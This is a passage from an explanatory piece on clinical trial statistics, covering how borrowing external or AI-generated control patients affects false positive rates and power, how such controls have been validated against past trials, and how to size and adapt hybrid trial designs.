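
Kopp-Schneider and colleagues recommend giving up strict control of false positives when external data are relevant, since insisting on it makes those data useless. Trial designers then have to judge how large an increase in false positives to accept, because no theorem can determine it.

A sponsor who is allowed to accept more false positives can gain power without external data by loosening the significance level. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, therefore recommend comparing a borrowing test with a trial-only test that has the same false positive rate. In the example trial, test-then-pool has 91% power without drift and a worst-case false positive rate of about 25%. A trial-only test at the 25% level has 96% power. On worst-case performance, the sponsor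 would do better to ignore the external controls and declare the looser significance level.

That comparison is harsh on borrowing, because the trial-only test gives 25% false positives at every drift, while test-then-pool gives about 3% when there is none. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, try to keep this advantage while capping the worst case. Their rule starts from the fact that full Bayesian borrowing is equivalent to a trial-only test whose significance level depends on the gap between the control groups. In the example trial, borrowing all 300 external controls declares an effect when

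treated mean − randomized mean > 1.70 − 0.75 × (randomized mean − external mean).

Each threshold corresponds to a significance level for the ordinary trial-only test. The rule uses that level unless it is above an upper cap or below a lower one, in which case it uses the cap. The upper cap limits false positives and the lower one limits the loss of power. In their simulations, Calderazzo and colleagues set the caps at 7.5% and 1%, which would give these levels in the example trial:

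| Randomized mean minus external mean | Level with full borrowing | Level with caps |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 0.5% | 1% |
| −1 point | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0 points | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| 1 point | 22% | 7.5% |
| 2 points | 44% | 7.5% |

The capped rule's false positive rate can't exceed 7.5%, however large the drift, whereas with uncapped borrowing the rate approaches 100% as drift grows. If the external average is exactly right, the capped rule has 84% power and a false positive rate of only 1.6%. A trial-only test at the 7.5% level has the same power, but its false positive rate is always 7.5%. So for the same worst-case false positive rate, accurate external controls reduce false positives but don't increase power.

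A second version of the rule gradually returns to the ordinary 2.5% test as the control groups move further apart. In a case study of a small proof-of-concept trial, Calderazzo and colleagues set caps of 7% and 0.2% and discarded the external data when the randomized mean was at least three standard deviations from its predicted value. They chose these figures for illustration and say that sponsors and regulators should agree on the caps. When they gave several methods the same maximum false positive rate, their rules lost less power relative to the best trial-only test than a robust mixture prior or an adaptive power prior.

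Each cap, as a significance level, can represent the harm of missing a real effect as a share of the combined harm of a miss and a false positive. At 2.5%, a false positive counts as 39 times as harmful as a miss. At 7.5%, it counts as about 12 times as harmful. The 12-to-1 ratio might be defensible for a fatal disease with no treatment, but it would be hard to defend for a new drug that competes with several good ones.

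### Averaging over plausible drift

Another reply is that a test shouldn't be judged by its worst-case error rate. If a 2-point drift is unlikely, the test's error rate at 2 points should count for less than its rate near zero. *Beyond the classical type I error* (Best, Ajimi and colleagues, 2023) proposes measures of this kind for Bayesian designs, including the average type I error rate, which weights the false positive rate at each drift by how plausible that drift is.

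Averaging the false positive rate requires a second prior, the design prior, which describes the drift that planners consider plausible. The analysis prior determines how much the trial borrows. With normal outcomes and a normal prior, the average false positive rate is exactly 2.5% if the two priors match, even with borrowing.

Suppose planners of the example trial think drift is equally likely in either direction, with a standard deviation of 1 point. As calculated earlier, the 300 external controls are then worth 75 patients. Averaged over the possible drifts, the false positive rate is 2.5% and power is 83%, compared with 69% power for the trial alone. This doesn't contradict Kopp-Schneider's proof, because the false positive rate still varies with drift. It is 1.6% if there is no drift and 11% if the external controls did 2 points worse than they should have.

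The result depends on how well the design prior matches the actual drift. If the standard deviation of drift is really 2 points, the average false positive rate is 5.6%. If it is 1 point but supportive care has improved, so that external controls do 1 point worse on average, the rate is 6.1%. Improving care is a common reason for drift, so a prior centred on zero will often favour the new drug too much. Calderazzo and colleagues point out that a very vague design prior doesn't solve the problem, since it gives most of its weight to implausibly large drifts.

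Averages make most sense for someone who will use the same procedure many times, such as a company running a series of early trials. They are less reassuring to a regulator who is reviewing one application and has a specific reason to suspect that its external controls did badly. Calderazzo and colleagues treat the average and worst-case standards as complementary, and suggest capping the worst case to protect against a wrong design prior.

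### How the methods compare under drift

*Leveraging external data in the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (Kotecha, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) compared six borrowing methods with two trial-only analyses in 12 simulated scenarios. A typical trial had 100 patients, randomized 2:1, and three external datasets of 25 control patients each. The outcome was response to treatment, and the target false positive rate was 5%.

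The trial-only analyses kept the false-positive rate close to 5% and had about 80% power in the basic scenario. A fixed-effects model, which gives each dataset its own baseline response rate, performed almost identically. As in the earlier A-TMLE example, estimating the drift freely leaves only information about covariates to borrow.

Propensity weighting, which doesn't correct drift, had a false-positive rate of 11% when baseline response rates differed between datasets, and 13% when an unmeasured characteristic that affected outcomes was more common in one dataset than the other. The rate for test-then-pool reached about 12% when both patient characteristics and baseline response rates differed. Kotecha and colleagues advise against both methods.

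They prefer a random-effects model, which treats the baseline rates as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread, much as the MAP prior does. Its false positive rate stayed below 5.7% in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and its power was 91% in some of them, compared with 80% for the simplest trial-only analysis.

In the remaining scenario, the model's false positive rate was 9%. All three external datasets had lower baseline response rates than the trial's controls, and one was far lower than the others. In the more favourable drift scenarios, some external datasets had higher response rates than the trial and others had lower ones, so their errors partly cancelled. On the log-odds scale, the external datasets averaged 0.17 below the trial in the favourable scenarios and 0.53 below it in the unfavourable one. The model's good record therefore depends on much the same assumption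 as a design prior centred on zero.

Kotecha and colleagues also tested the methods on real data from patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They repeatedly drew 75 to 175 control patients from a phase 3 trial and randomly divided them into imaginary treatment and control arms, so any apparent effect was a false positive. To simulate a working drug, they changed the outcomes of about 20% of the patients in the treatment arm who had died within a year. The external controls were 663 patients from a cancer centre and 45 from two small trials.

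Apart from fixed effects, the borrowing methods needed at most 95 patients for 80% power, while the trial-only analyses needed more than 115. These borrowing methods also had lower false positive rates, at under 3.5%. The proof rules out such a gain only as a guarantee across all possible drifts, and these datasets had only one pattern of drift. The cancer centre's patients had done slightly better than similar patients in the trial, which made the imaginary drug look worse.

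The example trial behaves the same way. If the external controls did half a point better than they should have, plain pooling has 86% power and a 0.8% false positive rate, so it has more power and fewer false positives than the trial alone. If they did half a point worse, the false positive rate is 6.3%.

Kotecha and colleagues also swapped the datasets, drawing the imaginary trials from the cancer centre and using the phase 3 controls as external data. In trials of 120 patients, the random-effects model overstated the drug's effect by about 3 percentage points, but its false positive rate stayed below 6%. This is good evidence for using the model in glioblastoma, where the available datasets agree fairly well. Kotecha and colleagues expect similar tests in other diseases to give different results, particularly where studies measure outcomes less consistently.

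## Does matching a past trial show that AI-generated controls can be trusted?

Developers of AI-generated controls usually support them by reanalyzing a finished trial. They replace the real control arm with generated patients and compare the new estimate of the drug's effect with the published one. A close match is encouraging, but sponsors want to use generated controls in new trials, where the drug's effect isn't already known.

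### SORAML

The best recent example uses SORAML, a trial that randomized people aged 60 or under with acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, to sorafenib or placebo on top of standard therapy. In July 2026 a largely German team reported replacing the placebo patients with AI-generated ones, matched to the 134 patients on sorafenib. According to Yang and colleagues, the team generated them by tuning a foundation model for tabular data (a general-purpose model for rows and columns) on 1,377 patients from earlier trials and a registry.

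The outcome was event-free survival. A hazard ratio of 0.64 means that events such as relapse or death occurred at a 36% lower rate on sorafenib.

| Comparison group | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo arm, original report | 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.91 |
| Placebo arm, reanalysis | 0.64 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| AI-generated controls | 0.66 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke (2026), in *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence*, write that this work, in which they took part, effectively reproduced the trial's outcome. For the point estimate that is clearly right. How much it proves is another matter, because the same sorafenib patients appear in both comparisons and largely cancel:

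0.66 / 0.64 = event rate on placebo / event rate among generated patients = 1.03.

So the test in effect compares generated patients with placebo patients, and the generated ones did about 3% better. But the placebo arm was small. If it contributes half the variance of the log hazard ratio, a rough 95% interval for that 1.03 runs from 0.83 to 1.28, even ignoring chance variation among the generated patients. At the lower end, a useless drug would appear to cut events by 17%, and SORAML's close match can't rule out a bias of that size.

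We can also learn almost nothing from one match about how much such gaps vary from trial to trial. The team knew the result they were trying to reproduce, and Röllig, the first author of SORAML's original report, also co-authored the reanalysis. That overlap isn't suspicious in itself, but knowing the result beforehand makes the match weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

Some other matches are even easier to achieve. Eckardt and colleagues cite a study that generated synthetic leukaemia patients from 500 participants in a trial and matched the survival seen in that same trial, which shows that a model can copy its training data. *Exploring synthetic controls in rare diseases with a proof of concept*, a study of spinal cord injury, used a test trial from the same clinical network that supplied the training data, and cautions that agreement may be worse elsewhere.

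A new single-arm trial could not repeat the SORAML check because it would have no placebo arm to compare with. The sponsor could still test the model on data from past patients held back from training, but accurate predictions for those patients don't guarantee accuracy for new ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore classify the SORAML result as exploratory. They add that specifying the analysis in advance wouldn't be enough to change this, because no planned sensitivity analysis could rule out confounding inherited from the training data.

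### How often non-randomized comparisons match trials

A single match is easier to judge if we know how often non-randomized comparisons in general match trand trial results. RCT-DUPLICATE measured this by imitating randomized trials with insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts at 30 finished drug trials and 2 that were still running. For each trial, the researchers registered a protocol, selected patients from three American claims databases who met similar entry criteria, and matched users of the two treatments on more than 100 characteristics.

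| Trials | Correlation with trial results (95% interval) | Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91) | 66% |
| 16 that the data could imitate closely | 0.93 (0.79 to 0.97) | 88% |
| 16 that they could not | 0.53 (0.00 to 0.83) | 50% |

The project chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, so 0.82 is not an estimate for trials in general. The researchers also defined "close" imitation after the fact, and the overall correlation ranges from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two outlying trials are removed.

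The correlation would be the same even if every database study had overstated its drug's benefit by the same amount. In fact, the errors averaged almost zero, but they were large for individual trials. The 95% range for the differences included database hazard ratios that were off from the trial's by a factor of nearly 1.5 in either direction. Part of that spread is due to chance in both the trials and the databases, but a sponsor relying on a single comparison is exposed to all of it.

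The worst failure was IMPACT, a trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The drug lowered the rate of flare-ups in the trial (ratio 0.85), but the claims data showed a significant increase (1.13). Trial participants had to stop their usual maintenance treatment at randomization, which the claims data could not reproduce.

The two unfinished trials provide the right kind of test, because the researchers made their predictions before the results were public. They predicted hazard ratios of 0.91 for CAROLINA and 1.35 for PRONOUNCE, and the actual results were 0.98 and 1.28. However, PRONOUNCE's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have fallen within it.

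A broader review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found weaker agreement. Across 106 pairs of emulations and trials, the correlation between results was 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation imitated the trial more closely. Almost all of the researchers could have known the trial's result before they started. They contrast this with earlier work on 16 observational studies published before their trials, which markedly overstated the treatments' benefits. Those studies mostly had looser designs, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from not knowing the trial's result.

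These rates may be too high for AI-generated controls. RCT-DUPLICATE took both treatment groups from the same databases, so errors in recording outcomes partly cancelled. They are less likely to cancel with a generated control arm, because the treated patients come from the trial and the controls come from other data. However, a model trained on earlier trials, as SORAML's partly was, has better outcome data than insurance claims provide.

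### A test that hides the drug

A simulator can also predict a trial's results fairly well without accounting for which drug was tested, because remission rates in a given bowel disease tend to fall within a familiar range and new drugs tend to beat placebo by a familiar margin. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) introduces a way to measure this problem.

Koyun extracted 9,996 comparisons between a treatment arm and a comparator arm from 7,207 finished phase 2 and 3 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Each simulator predicted the difference between the arms twice. One version had the full description of the trial. The other lacked everything that identified the treatment but kept the disease, outcome, eligibility rules and type of comparator. The score, called interventional skill, is

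1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown) / (mean squared error with the treatment hidden).

It is zero if knowing the treatment doesn't help, and negative if it makes the predictions worse. The main test used 878 comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes from 655 trials that posted results in 2023 or later. In the table, "error removed" is the improvement over predicting the same average difference for every trial.

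| Simulator | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

All four simulators predict treatment effects by the usual standard of accuracy, but the registry-trained model did better without information about the drug. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model given only the registered protocol, did use that information. When Koyun swapped the two arms in its prompt, its prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. Its skill was still far below 0.82, the maximum possible given chance variation in the trials, and its 90% intervals contained the true result only 70% of the time.

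The scores probably understate how much the models have learned about drugs. With the treatment hidden, Haiku still identified its class from the rest of the protocol 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, so the scores with the treatment hidden already reflect some knowledge of the drug.

Koyun concludes that the result argues against using registry-trained simulators to replace or shrink control arms. This follows for simulators that predict both arms, but less directly for generated controls, which only have to show how patients fare without the new drug. A model can do that well without capturing the drug's effect, and PROCOVA's model uses no information about the treatment.

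A secondary result is more relevant to control arms. When the registry-trained model predicted the event rate in one arm at a time, it removed only about a quarter of the error. It had only trial-level information, so a model trained on individual patients with one disease should do better. Koyun's approach still suggests checking studies like SORAML by running the same analysis with the real training patients. If matching sorafenib patients to some of those 1,377 people also gave a hazard ratio near 0.66, the result would be due mainly to the training data, and the AI would have added little.

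### How generated controls go wrong

Inherited confounding is the hardest problem to detect. In a registry, doctors decided who received which treatment, often for reasons they didn't record. If the patients on standard therapy were frailer than their records show and did 2 points worse as a result, a perfect generator will produce controls who also do 2 points worse. The usual quality checks measure how closely generated patients resemble the real ones, so a model scores better for copying the bias. Eckardt and colleagues warn that models may amplify such biases, including local habits in choosing treatments. They recommend training on several sources, which helps if the sources have different biases but not if doctors everywhere steer frail patients toward the same treatment.

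Placebo responses also vary between trials for reasons that baseline data don't capture. According to the spinal cord study, generated controls leave out placebo effects and any harm from the procedure used to give an invasive treatment. These errors work in opposite directions, but they can't be assumed to cancel. In a trial that injects a drug into the spine, leaving out the placebo response makes the controls do too badly, so the drug looks better than it is, while leaving out the harm of the injection makes them do too well, so the drug looks worse.

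Another risk is that generated data can hide how few patients of a given type were in the training data. Suppose only 5 of the example trial's 300 external controls are over 75. A generator could still produce 1,000 patients over 75, and their average would appear to have a standard error of 0.3 points. But the information about this age group comes from those five people, whose average has a standard error of 4.5 points, or from younger patients whom the model treats as similar.

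Eckardt and colleagues want generated controls because cancer trials now compete for patients in small molecular subgroups, and each patient in one trial's control arm is unavailable to test another trial's new drug. But they also stress that no model can generate a type of patient that barely appears in its training data. They propose generating patients on standard care, for whom records are plentiful. That works only if enough of those records include the molecular test that defines the subgroup.

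A language model's training data may include the published results it is supposed to predict, and a registry may include some of the trial's own patients. Either would produce an excellent match to the past trial without showing that the method can predict a future one. Koyun checked for leakage of published results in Llama 3.1, whose training data end in December 2023. On 217 comparisons from trials that finished and reported after that date, the model's interventional skill was 0.01, compared with 0.10 on the others. Leakage would produce a gap like this, but the difference was well within chance. Hardly any of the test trials were recent enough to run the same check on the Claude models.

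Sponsors also have a great deal of freedom in choosing a model, and even a fixed model produces a different cohort each time it runs. Suppose the sponsor of the example trial drops its randomized controls, generates 20 cohorts of 300 patients from one unbiased model, and keeps the cohort with the lowest average. That average will typically be 1.1 points below the model's own, so a useless drug starts with a 1.1-point advantage. The false positive rate is about 23%, compared with 5% for a cohort picked at random. (The 5% is already too high because the analysis treats generated patients as real.)

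Eckardt and colleagues propose that independent third parties generate the controls and withhold them from sponsors and investigators until data collection in the treated arm is complete. This would stop a sponsor from picking a favourable cohort, but it wouldn't correct bias in the model itself.

### Counting generated patients as real

False precision is the easiest risk to quantify. Suppose the example trial compares its 200 treated patients with external controls only. If the analysis counts each of the 300 external patients once, the standard error is √(100/200 + 100/300) = 0.91 points, so the estimate must exceed 1.79 points to be significant. The false positive rate is 2.5% with no drift and 59% with 2 points of drift, even without false precision.

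Suppose a model trained on those 300 patients generates 10,000 controls, and the analyst counts them as real people. The calculated standard error falls to √(100/200 + 100/10,000) = 0.71, and the significance threshold falls to 1.40. But the average of the generated controls still contains the chance error from the original 300 patients, so the true standard error is √(100/200 + 100/300 + 100/10,000) = 0.92.

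| Analysis | False positives, no drift | False positives, with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 300 external patients | 2.5% | 59% |
| 10,000 generated patients, counted as real | 6% | 74% |

Generating more patients barely changes these figures, since the calculated standard error is already close to its minimum of 0.71.

A simple correction is to multiply the standard error of the generated average by √(1 + m/n), where n is the number of patients the model was trained on and m is the number it generates. Here that factor is 5.9, which raises the standard error from 0.1 to 0.59 and restores the 2.5% rate when there is no drift. The correction does not account for drift, so the rate with drift returns only to about 59%.

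The correction also assumes that the generator learns averages as efficiently as a direct calculation would. In simulations, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023, *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*) found that treating generated data as observed produced far too many false positives, even when the estimates were unbiased. The correction didn't solve this for deep generative models, partly because these models' errors shrink more slowly as the training data grow. If the generator's average in the example were typically off by 1 point instead of 0.58, the corrected analysis would still have a false positive rate of about 7%.

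*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) tests a correction for the generator's bias in an example with 500 real patients. Without the correction, the intervals calculated from the generated data excluded the true difference in risk between two treatments in 7 of 15 repetitions. With it, all 15 intervals contained the true difference. The method corrects errors introduced by the generator, so it can't remove drift already present in the training data.

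False precision was probably a minor issue in SORAML, and undetected drift is the bigger concern. Yang and colleagues rightly object that SORAML's interval leaves out the generative model's uncertainty. But if the team matched one generated patient to each of the 134 on sorafenib, including that uncertainty would widen the interval by a factor of √(1 + 134/1,377), or about 1.05. Even if only a few hundred of the 1,377 training patients closely resembled SORAML's, the interval would not widen dramatically.

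### What randomized controls repair

If a new trial keeps some randomized controls, researchers can compare the generated patients with them, as in SORAML. This comparison has the usual limits of a small control arm, but it can show a large difference between the two groups.

Seeing the gap isn't enough if the analysis ignores it. If the example trial pools its 100 randomized controls with the 10,000 generated ones and counts them all as real, the generated patients make up 99% of the controls. The false positive rate is still about 6% without drift and 74% with it. Counting the generated patients as only 300, the number of patients they were generated from, lowers the rate with drift to 41%, the same as for plain pooling.

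Randomized controls reliably remove the bias only when the analysis uses them to correct the model, as PROCOVA does. This correction protects the overall result but not every subgroup. If patients over 75 are as rare in the trial as in the training data, only about two of the 100 randomized controls will be that old, which is far too few to show whether the model's predictions for that age group are wrong.

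Randomized controls also don't prevent a sponsor from trying several generators and keeping the one that best matches those controls. The match then no longer tests the generator, because the sponsor chose the generator for its match. The sponsor has to fix the model, the number of generated patients and the weight they receive before anyone sees the trial's outcomes.

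## How many patients to randomize to control

A sponsor has to choose the size of the control arm before the trial starts, without knowing whether the external controls will agree with the randomized ones. Assigning fewer patients to control and more to treatment means fewer people on placebo and, if the external controls are sound, usually more power. But it weakens the analysis that uses only the trial's own data, which the sponsor will need if the external controls prove unusable, and it leaves fewer randomized controls to check the external ones against.

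### What each ratio costs

The table keeps the example trial's 300 patients and 300 external controls and changes only the randomization ratio. The power columns assume a true effect of 3 points. The last column assumes a drug with no effect and 2 points of drift.

| Treatment : control | Randomized controls | Power, trial alone | Power, pooled, no drift | False positives, pooled, with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
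| 1:1 | 150 | 74% | 89% | 29% |
| 2:1 | 100 | 69% | 93% | 41% |
| 4:1 | 60 | 55% | 95% | 52% |

Going from 2:1 to 4:1 spares 40 people a placebo and raises the power of the pooled analysis by 2 points. But if the sponsor has to drop the external controls, the trial has 14 points less power than it would at 2:1. The false positive rate under drift also rises by 11 points, because external patients make up 83% of the pooled controls instead of 75%. Testing for drift before pooling detects the 2-point drift 52% of the time at 1:1 but 29% at 4:1, so the false positive rate of test-then-pool rises from 14% to 37%.

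On power alone, then, 4:1 is a poor choice. The better argument for it is recruitment, which isn't reflected in the table because enrolment is fixed at 300. If patients will join a trial that gives them an 80% chance of the new drug but not one that gives them a 50% chance, the 1:1 trial may never enrol enough patients.

Pocock's formula can also be used to judge the ratios. For this trial, 2:1 gives the most precise estimate if the external controls' bias is typically about 0.8 points, and 4:1 does if it is about 0.5. A sponsor who proposes 4:1 for precision is therefore assuming that the external controls give the control outcome to within a twentieth of a standard deviation.

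### Formulas for the size of the trial

Sponsors often start from the other end. They set the power, usually at 80%, and ask how few patients they can enrol. If the external controls have no drift and the same baseline characteristics as the trial's patients, the standard error is

√(σ²/treated patients + σ²/(randomized controls + external controls)),

where σ² is the outcome variance. For 80% power, the true effect must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. At 2:1 randomization, the example trial would need 393 patients without external controls and 174 with them. But if the external controls turn out to be unusable after those 174 patients have enrolled, the trial has 46% power.

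Real external patients also differ at baseline, which makes them worth less. Zhu, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Hybrid Controlled Trials*, allow for this with what they call a "5+3" design. Five inputs are the ones any trial needs: the effect, the share of patients on treatment, the significance level, the power, and the outcome's variance or control response rate. The other three describe the external controls:

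- The number of external controls without drift. The sponsor can count all of them or discount the total.
- An overlap coefficient, which compares the sampling propensity scores of trial and external patients. It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical, and 0.80 indicates fairly poor overlap.
- The correlation between control outcomes and the characteristics that distinguish the two groups of patients.

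Their calculation gives every control, randomized or external, the weight π(X)/(1 − aπ(X)), where π(X) is the sampling propensity score and a is the share of trial patients assigned to treatment. This weight can't exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 4 at 3:1 randomization, so no single external patient can dominate the estimate. With perfect overlap, the standard error is the simple one above. Otherwise, a computer searches for the smallest trial with enough power, because the propensity scores depend on the trial's size.

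Zhu and colleagues use the example of INJeCT-LUNG, a phase 2 trial in operable lung cancer that adds an injection of paclitaxel into the tumour to standard drug treatment. Under the protocol's assumptions, 48.5% of control patients and 60.3% of patients on the new treatment will be alive and free of further cancer events after 48 months. The test is one-sided at the 10% significance level. Two earlier trials would supply 300 external controls, with an assumed overlap of 0.90 and correlation of 0.20. The table gives the number of trial patients needed for 80% power.

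| Treatment : control | No external controls | 100 without drift | 200 without drift | 300 without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 318 | 260 | 232 | 216 |
| 2:1 | 360 | 252 | 207 | 183 |
| 3:1 | 428 | 268 | 204 | 176 |

The best ratio depends on how many good external controls are available. A 1:1 ratio needs the fewest patients when there are none, but 2:1 needs the fewest when there are 100. The planned trial is in the bottom right corner, with 132 patients on treatment and 44 randomized controls. By the same arithmetic, those 176 patients would give about 53% power without the external controls, even at the lenient 10% significance level. With 44 randomized controls, the trial would also detect a 10-point drift only about a quarter of the time, although a drift of that size is nearly as large as the expected benefit.

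The required sample size is also sensitive to overlap. The trial needs 140 patients if overlap is perfect and 220 if it is 0.80, while changing the correlation from 0 to 0.30 adds at most one patient. Overlap depends only on baseline data, so the sponsor can recheck it after the first patients enrol without looking at outcomes, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. The number of drift-free controls is harder to justify. Discounting it makes sense when some external patients are unsuitable and the analysis can identify them. In the example trial, drift affects all external controls equally, so the right number is either 300 or zero, and planning for 150 would be wrong in both cases. Zhu and colleagues state that their calculation doesn't protect the false positive rate against drift.

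Gao, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Designing Efficient Hybrid and Single-Arm Trials*, plan for a doubly robust analysis, which usually needs fewer patients. The required number is

V × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²,

where V is the variance of the estimated effect, multiplied by the number of trial patients. To calculate V, the sponsor estimates the outcome variance from the external controls, both before and after adjusting for baseline data, then specifies how the trial will differ. By default, the two populations have the same variances and baseline characteristics, and the drug helps everyone equally.

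Gao and colleagues simulated a trial with 1,000 comparable external controls. If 90% of patients receive the treatment, a covariate-adjusted analysis of the trial alone needs 437 patients, while the hybrid design needs 46. About five of those 46 would be controls, far too few to check whether the external controls are comparable. When external controls are scarce, randomizing too few patients to control also makes the trial larger. With only 60 external controls, the hybrid trial needs 126 patients when half receive the treatment, 116 when 70% do and 153 when 90% do.

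They also redesigned an antidepressant trial to detect a 1-point difference on a standard depression scale. The redesigned trial would need 458 patients with a simple comparison, 421 with covariate adjustment and 238 with 1,000 external controls. But they had no external data, so they created the 1,000 controls by resampling the trial's own 88 control patients. Resampling rules out systematic drift and treats the information from 88 people as if it came from 1,000. The example shows how the calculation works, but it is poor evidence that a real trial could enroll 183 fewer patients.

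### Replanning two lung cancer trials

A sponsor with patient-level data can simulate the planned trial instead of using a formula. Damone, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Incorporating external controls in the design of randomized clinical trials*, using two finished trials of atezolizumab in advanced lung cancer. They halved each control arm and added patients from Flatiron, an American database of health records. Their version of the power prior weights each external patient separately by how well that patient's survival fits the survival predicted from the trial data. Before the analysis, they used simulations to choose a transformation of the weights that limits false positives. This transformation moves most weights towards 0.5, so a sponsor needs about two external patients for each control it leaves out.

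The second trial, IMpower150, had found a survival benefit. Its hybrid version used 353 treated patients and 166 randomized controls, about a quarter fewer trial patients than the original comparison, and added 248 external controls. Across 3,000 resampled trials, power was 47% without the external controls, 70% when they were pooled at full weight, 80% when each counted as half a patient, and 89% when each had an individual weight.

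Counting external patients at half weight gave more power than counting them in full, which is odd. It also gave narrower confidence intervals for the hazard ratio, with an average width of 0.35 compared with 0.41 for pooling. Using half the information can't be more precise than using all of it, so part of the gain probably comes from switching to a different survival model, and the 47% isn't a fair baseline.

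The reported false positive rate of 3.3%, against a target of 5%, comes from the other trial, IMpower132. That trial had not found a significant benefit, and Damone and colleagues assumed the drug had no effect. Its external controls also moved the estimate towards no effect, so the simulation never tested drift in the direction that produces false positives.

### Changing the ratio partway

With both approaches, the sponsor chooses the ratio before any randomized control has an outcome. Ventz, Khozin and colleagues (2022), in *The design and evaluation of hybrid controlled trials that leverage external data*, propose starting at 1:1 and reconsidering the ratio at an interim analysis. This analysis measures how much the randomized and external controls differ after adjustment for baseline data. If the drug looks futile, the trial stops. If the two control groups agree, later patients can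 be randomized 2:1 or all receive the new treatment. A second check at the end determines whether the external controls are included in the final analysis. Polley, Schwartz and Dignam (2021), in *Hybrid Designs for Using External Controls in Phase 3 Glioblastoma Trials*, outline the same strategy.

Ventz and colleagues tested their design by resampling real glioblastoma patients into trials of up to 100 people, with the interim analysis after 50. The table shows power for each of the three datasets they drew from.

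| Source of trial patients | Randomized trial | Hybrid, 1:1 throughout | Hybrid, then 2:1 | Hybrid, then all treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier phase 3 trial | 58% | 73% | 78% | 84% |
| Dana-Farber Cancer Institute | 63% | 77% | 82% | 88% |
| UCLA | 58% | 73% | 78% | 85% |

False positive rates stayed between 4% and 6%. More than half of the gain came from borrowing at an unchanged 1:1 ratio, so a sponsor who is nervous about shrinking the control arm can keep that ratio and still benefit. Glioblastoma is a favourable case for borrowing because these datasets recorded all the major prognostic characteristics and agreed well with each other.

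Small cell lung cancer was harder, because the datasets shared only three prognostic variables. In trials of 75 patients, all of the last 25 received the new treatment. The hybrid design's false positive rate was 8% when the patients came from one of the three studies and 5% when they came from either of the other two. The rate reached 59% in a trial with only external controls. When Ventz and colleagues shuffled patients between the studies to remove any drift, the hybrid design had 65% to 80% power, compared with 43% to 62% for an ordinary trial.

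In the artificial scenarios, the hybrid design did worst when the hidden bias was modest. Its false positive rate reached 9% in one such scenario, compared with 15% for a trial with only external controls. Much larger biases pushed the externally controlled trial's rate above 70%, but the hybrid design's rate stayed at 5% to 8% because the checks detected the bias.

Giving the treatment to everyone in the second stage has two further drawbacks. Those patients have no controls from the same period, so an improvement in care halfway through the trial would look like a drug effect. And in a blinded trial, doctors who learn of the change will know what every new patient is taking.

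Ratta, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size reassessment in Bayesian hybrid clinical trials*, make the adjustment gradual. At the interim analysis, they compare two probability distributions for the average control outcome, one from the trial and one from historical data. They convert the distance between them into a similarity score from 0 to 1, and set the score to zero if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. Then

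second-stage controls = planned number × (1 − similarity/λ).

Suppose the trial has 50 controls left to enrol and the similarity is 0.8. With λ = 1, it enrols 10 more, and the historical data count as the other 40 in the final analysis. With λ = 2, it enrols 30 more, and the historical data count as the other 20. The sponsor can either run a smaller trial or give the new treatment to the patients who would have been controls.

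In their simulations of a 200-patient trial, an interim analysis after 30% of patients saved an average of 43 controls when the historical data were accurate, compared with 22 for an analysis after 60%. But the early analysis had only 30 randomized controls. Depending on the direction of drift, it raised the false positive rate by up to 9 percentage points or lowered power by up to 18. The later analysis lowered power by at most 6 points.

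To choose the timing and threshold, Ratta and colleagues ask clinicians for a maximum acceptable drift, then keep the chance of any borrowing at that drift below a limit. Their example is a Crohn's disease trial with 40 patients planned per arm and a standard deviation of 88 points. With a maximum drift of 40 points and a limit of about 15%, the interim analysis comes after 16 controls, and the design saves an average of 13 patients if there is no drift. But 40 points is 0.45 standard deviations, equivalent to 4.5 points in the example trial, which is more than the drug's effect there. With a drift of 20 points, the trial would still borrow about 40% of the time. They point out that a 20-point maximum would be hard to reconcile with the historical data, which already make a difference of that size quite likely. That seems to me a reason to doubt the historical data in this case rather than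 to tolerate the drift.

In this design, the interim result fixes the weight given to the historical data. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes an earlier design that recalculates the weight at the end from all the trial's controls, much as Ventz and colleagues repeat their check. Recalculating gives better protection against false positives, but the sponsor may discover that the external controls don't fit after cutting the control arm. All of these designs need outcomes soon after enrolment. If survival takes years to measure, recruitment may be nearly over before the interim analysis.

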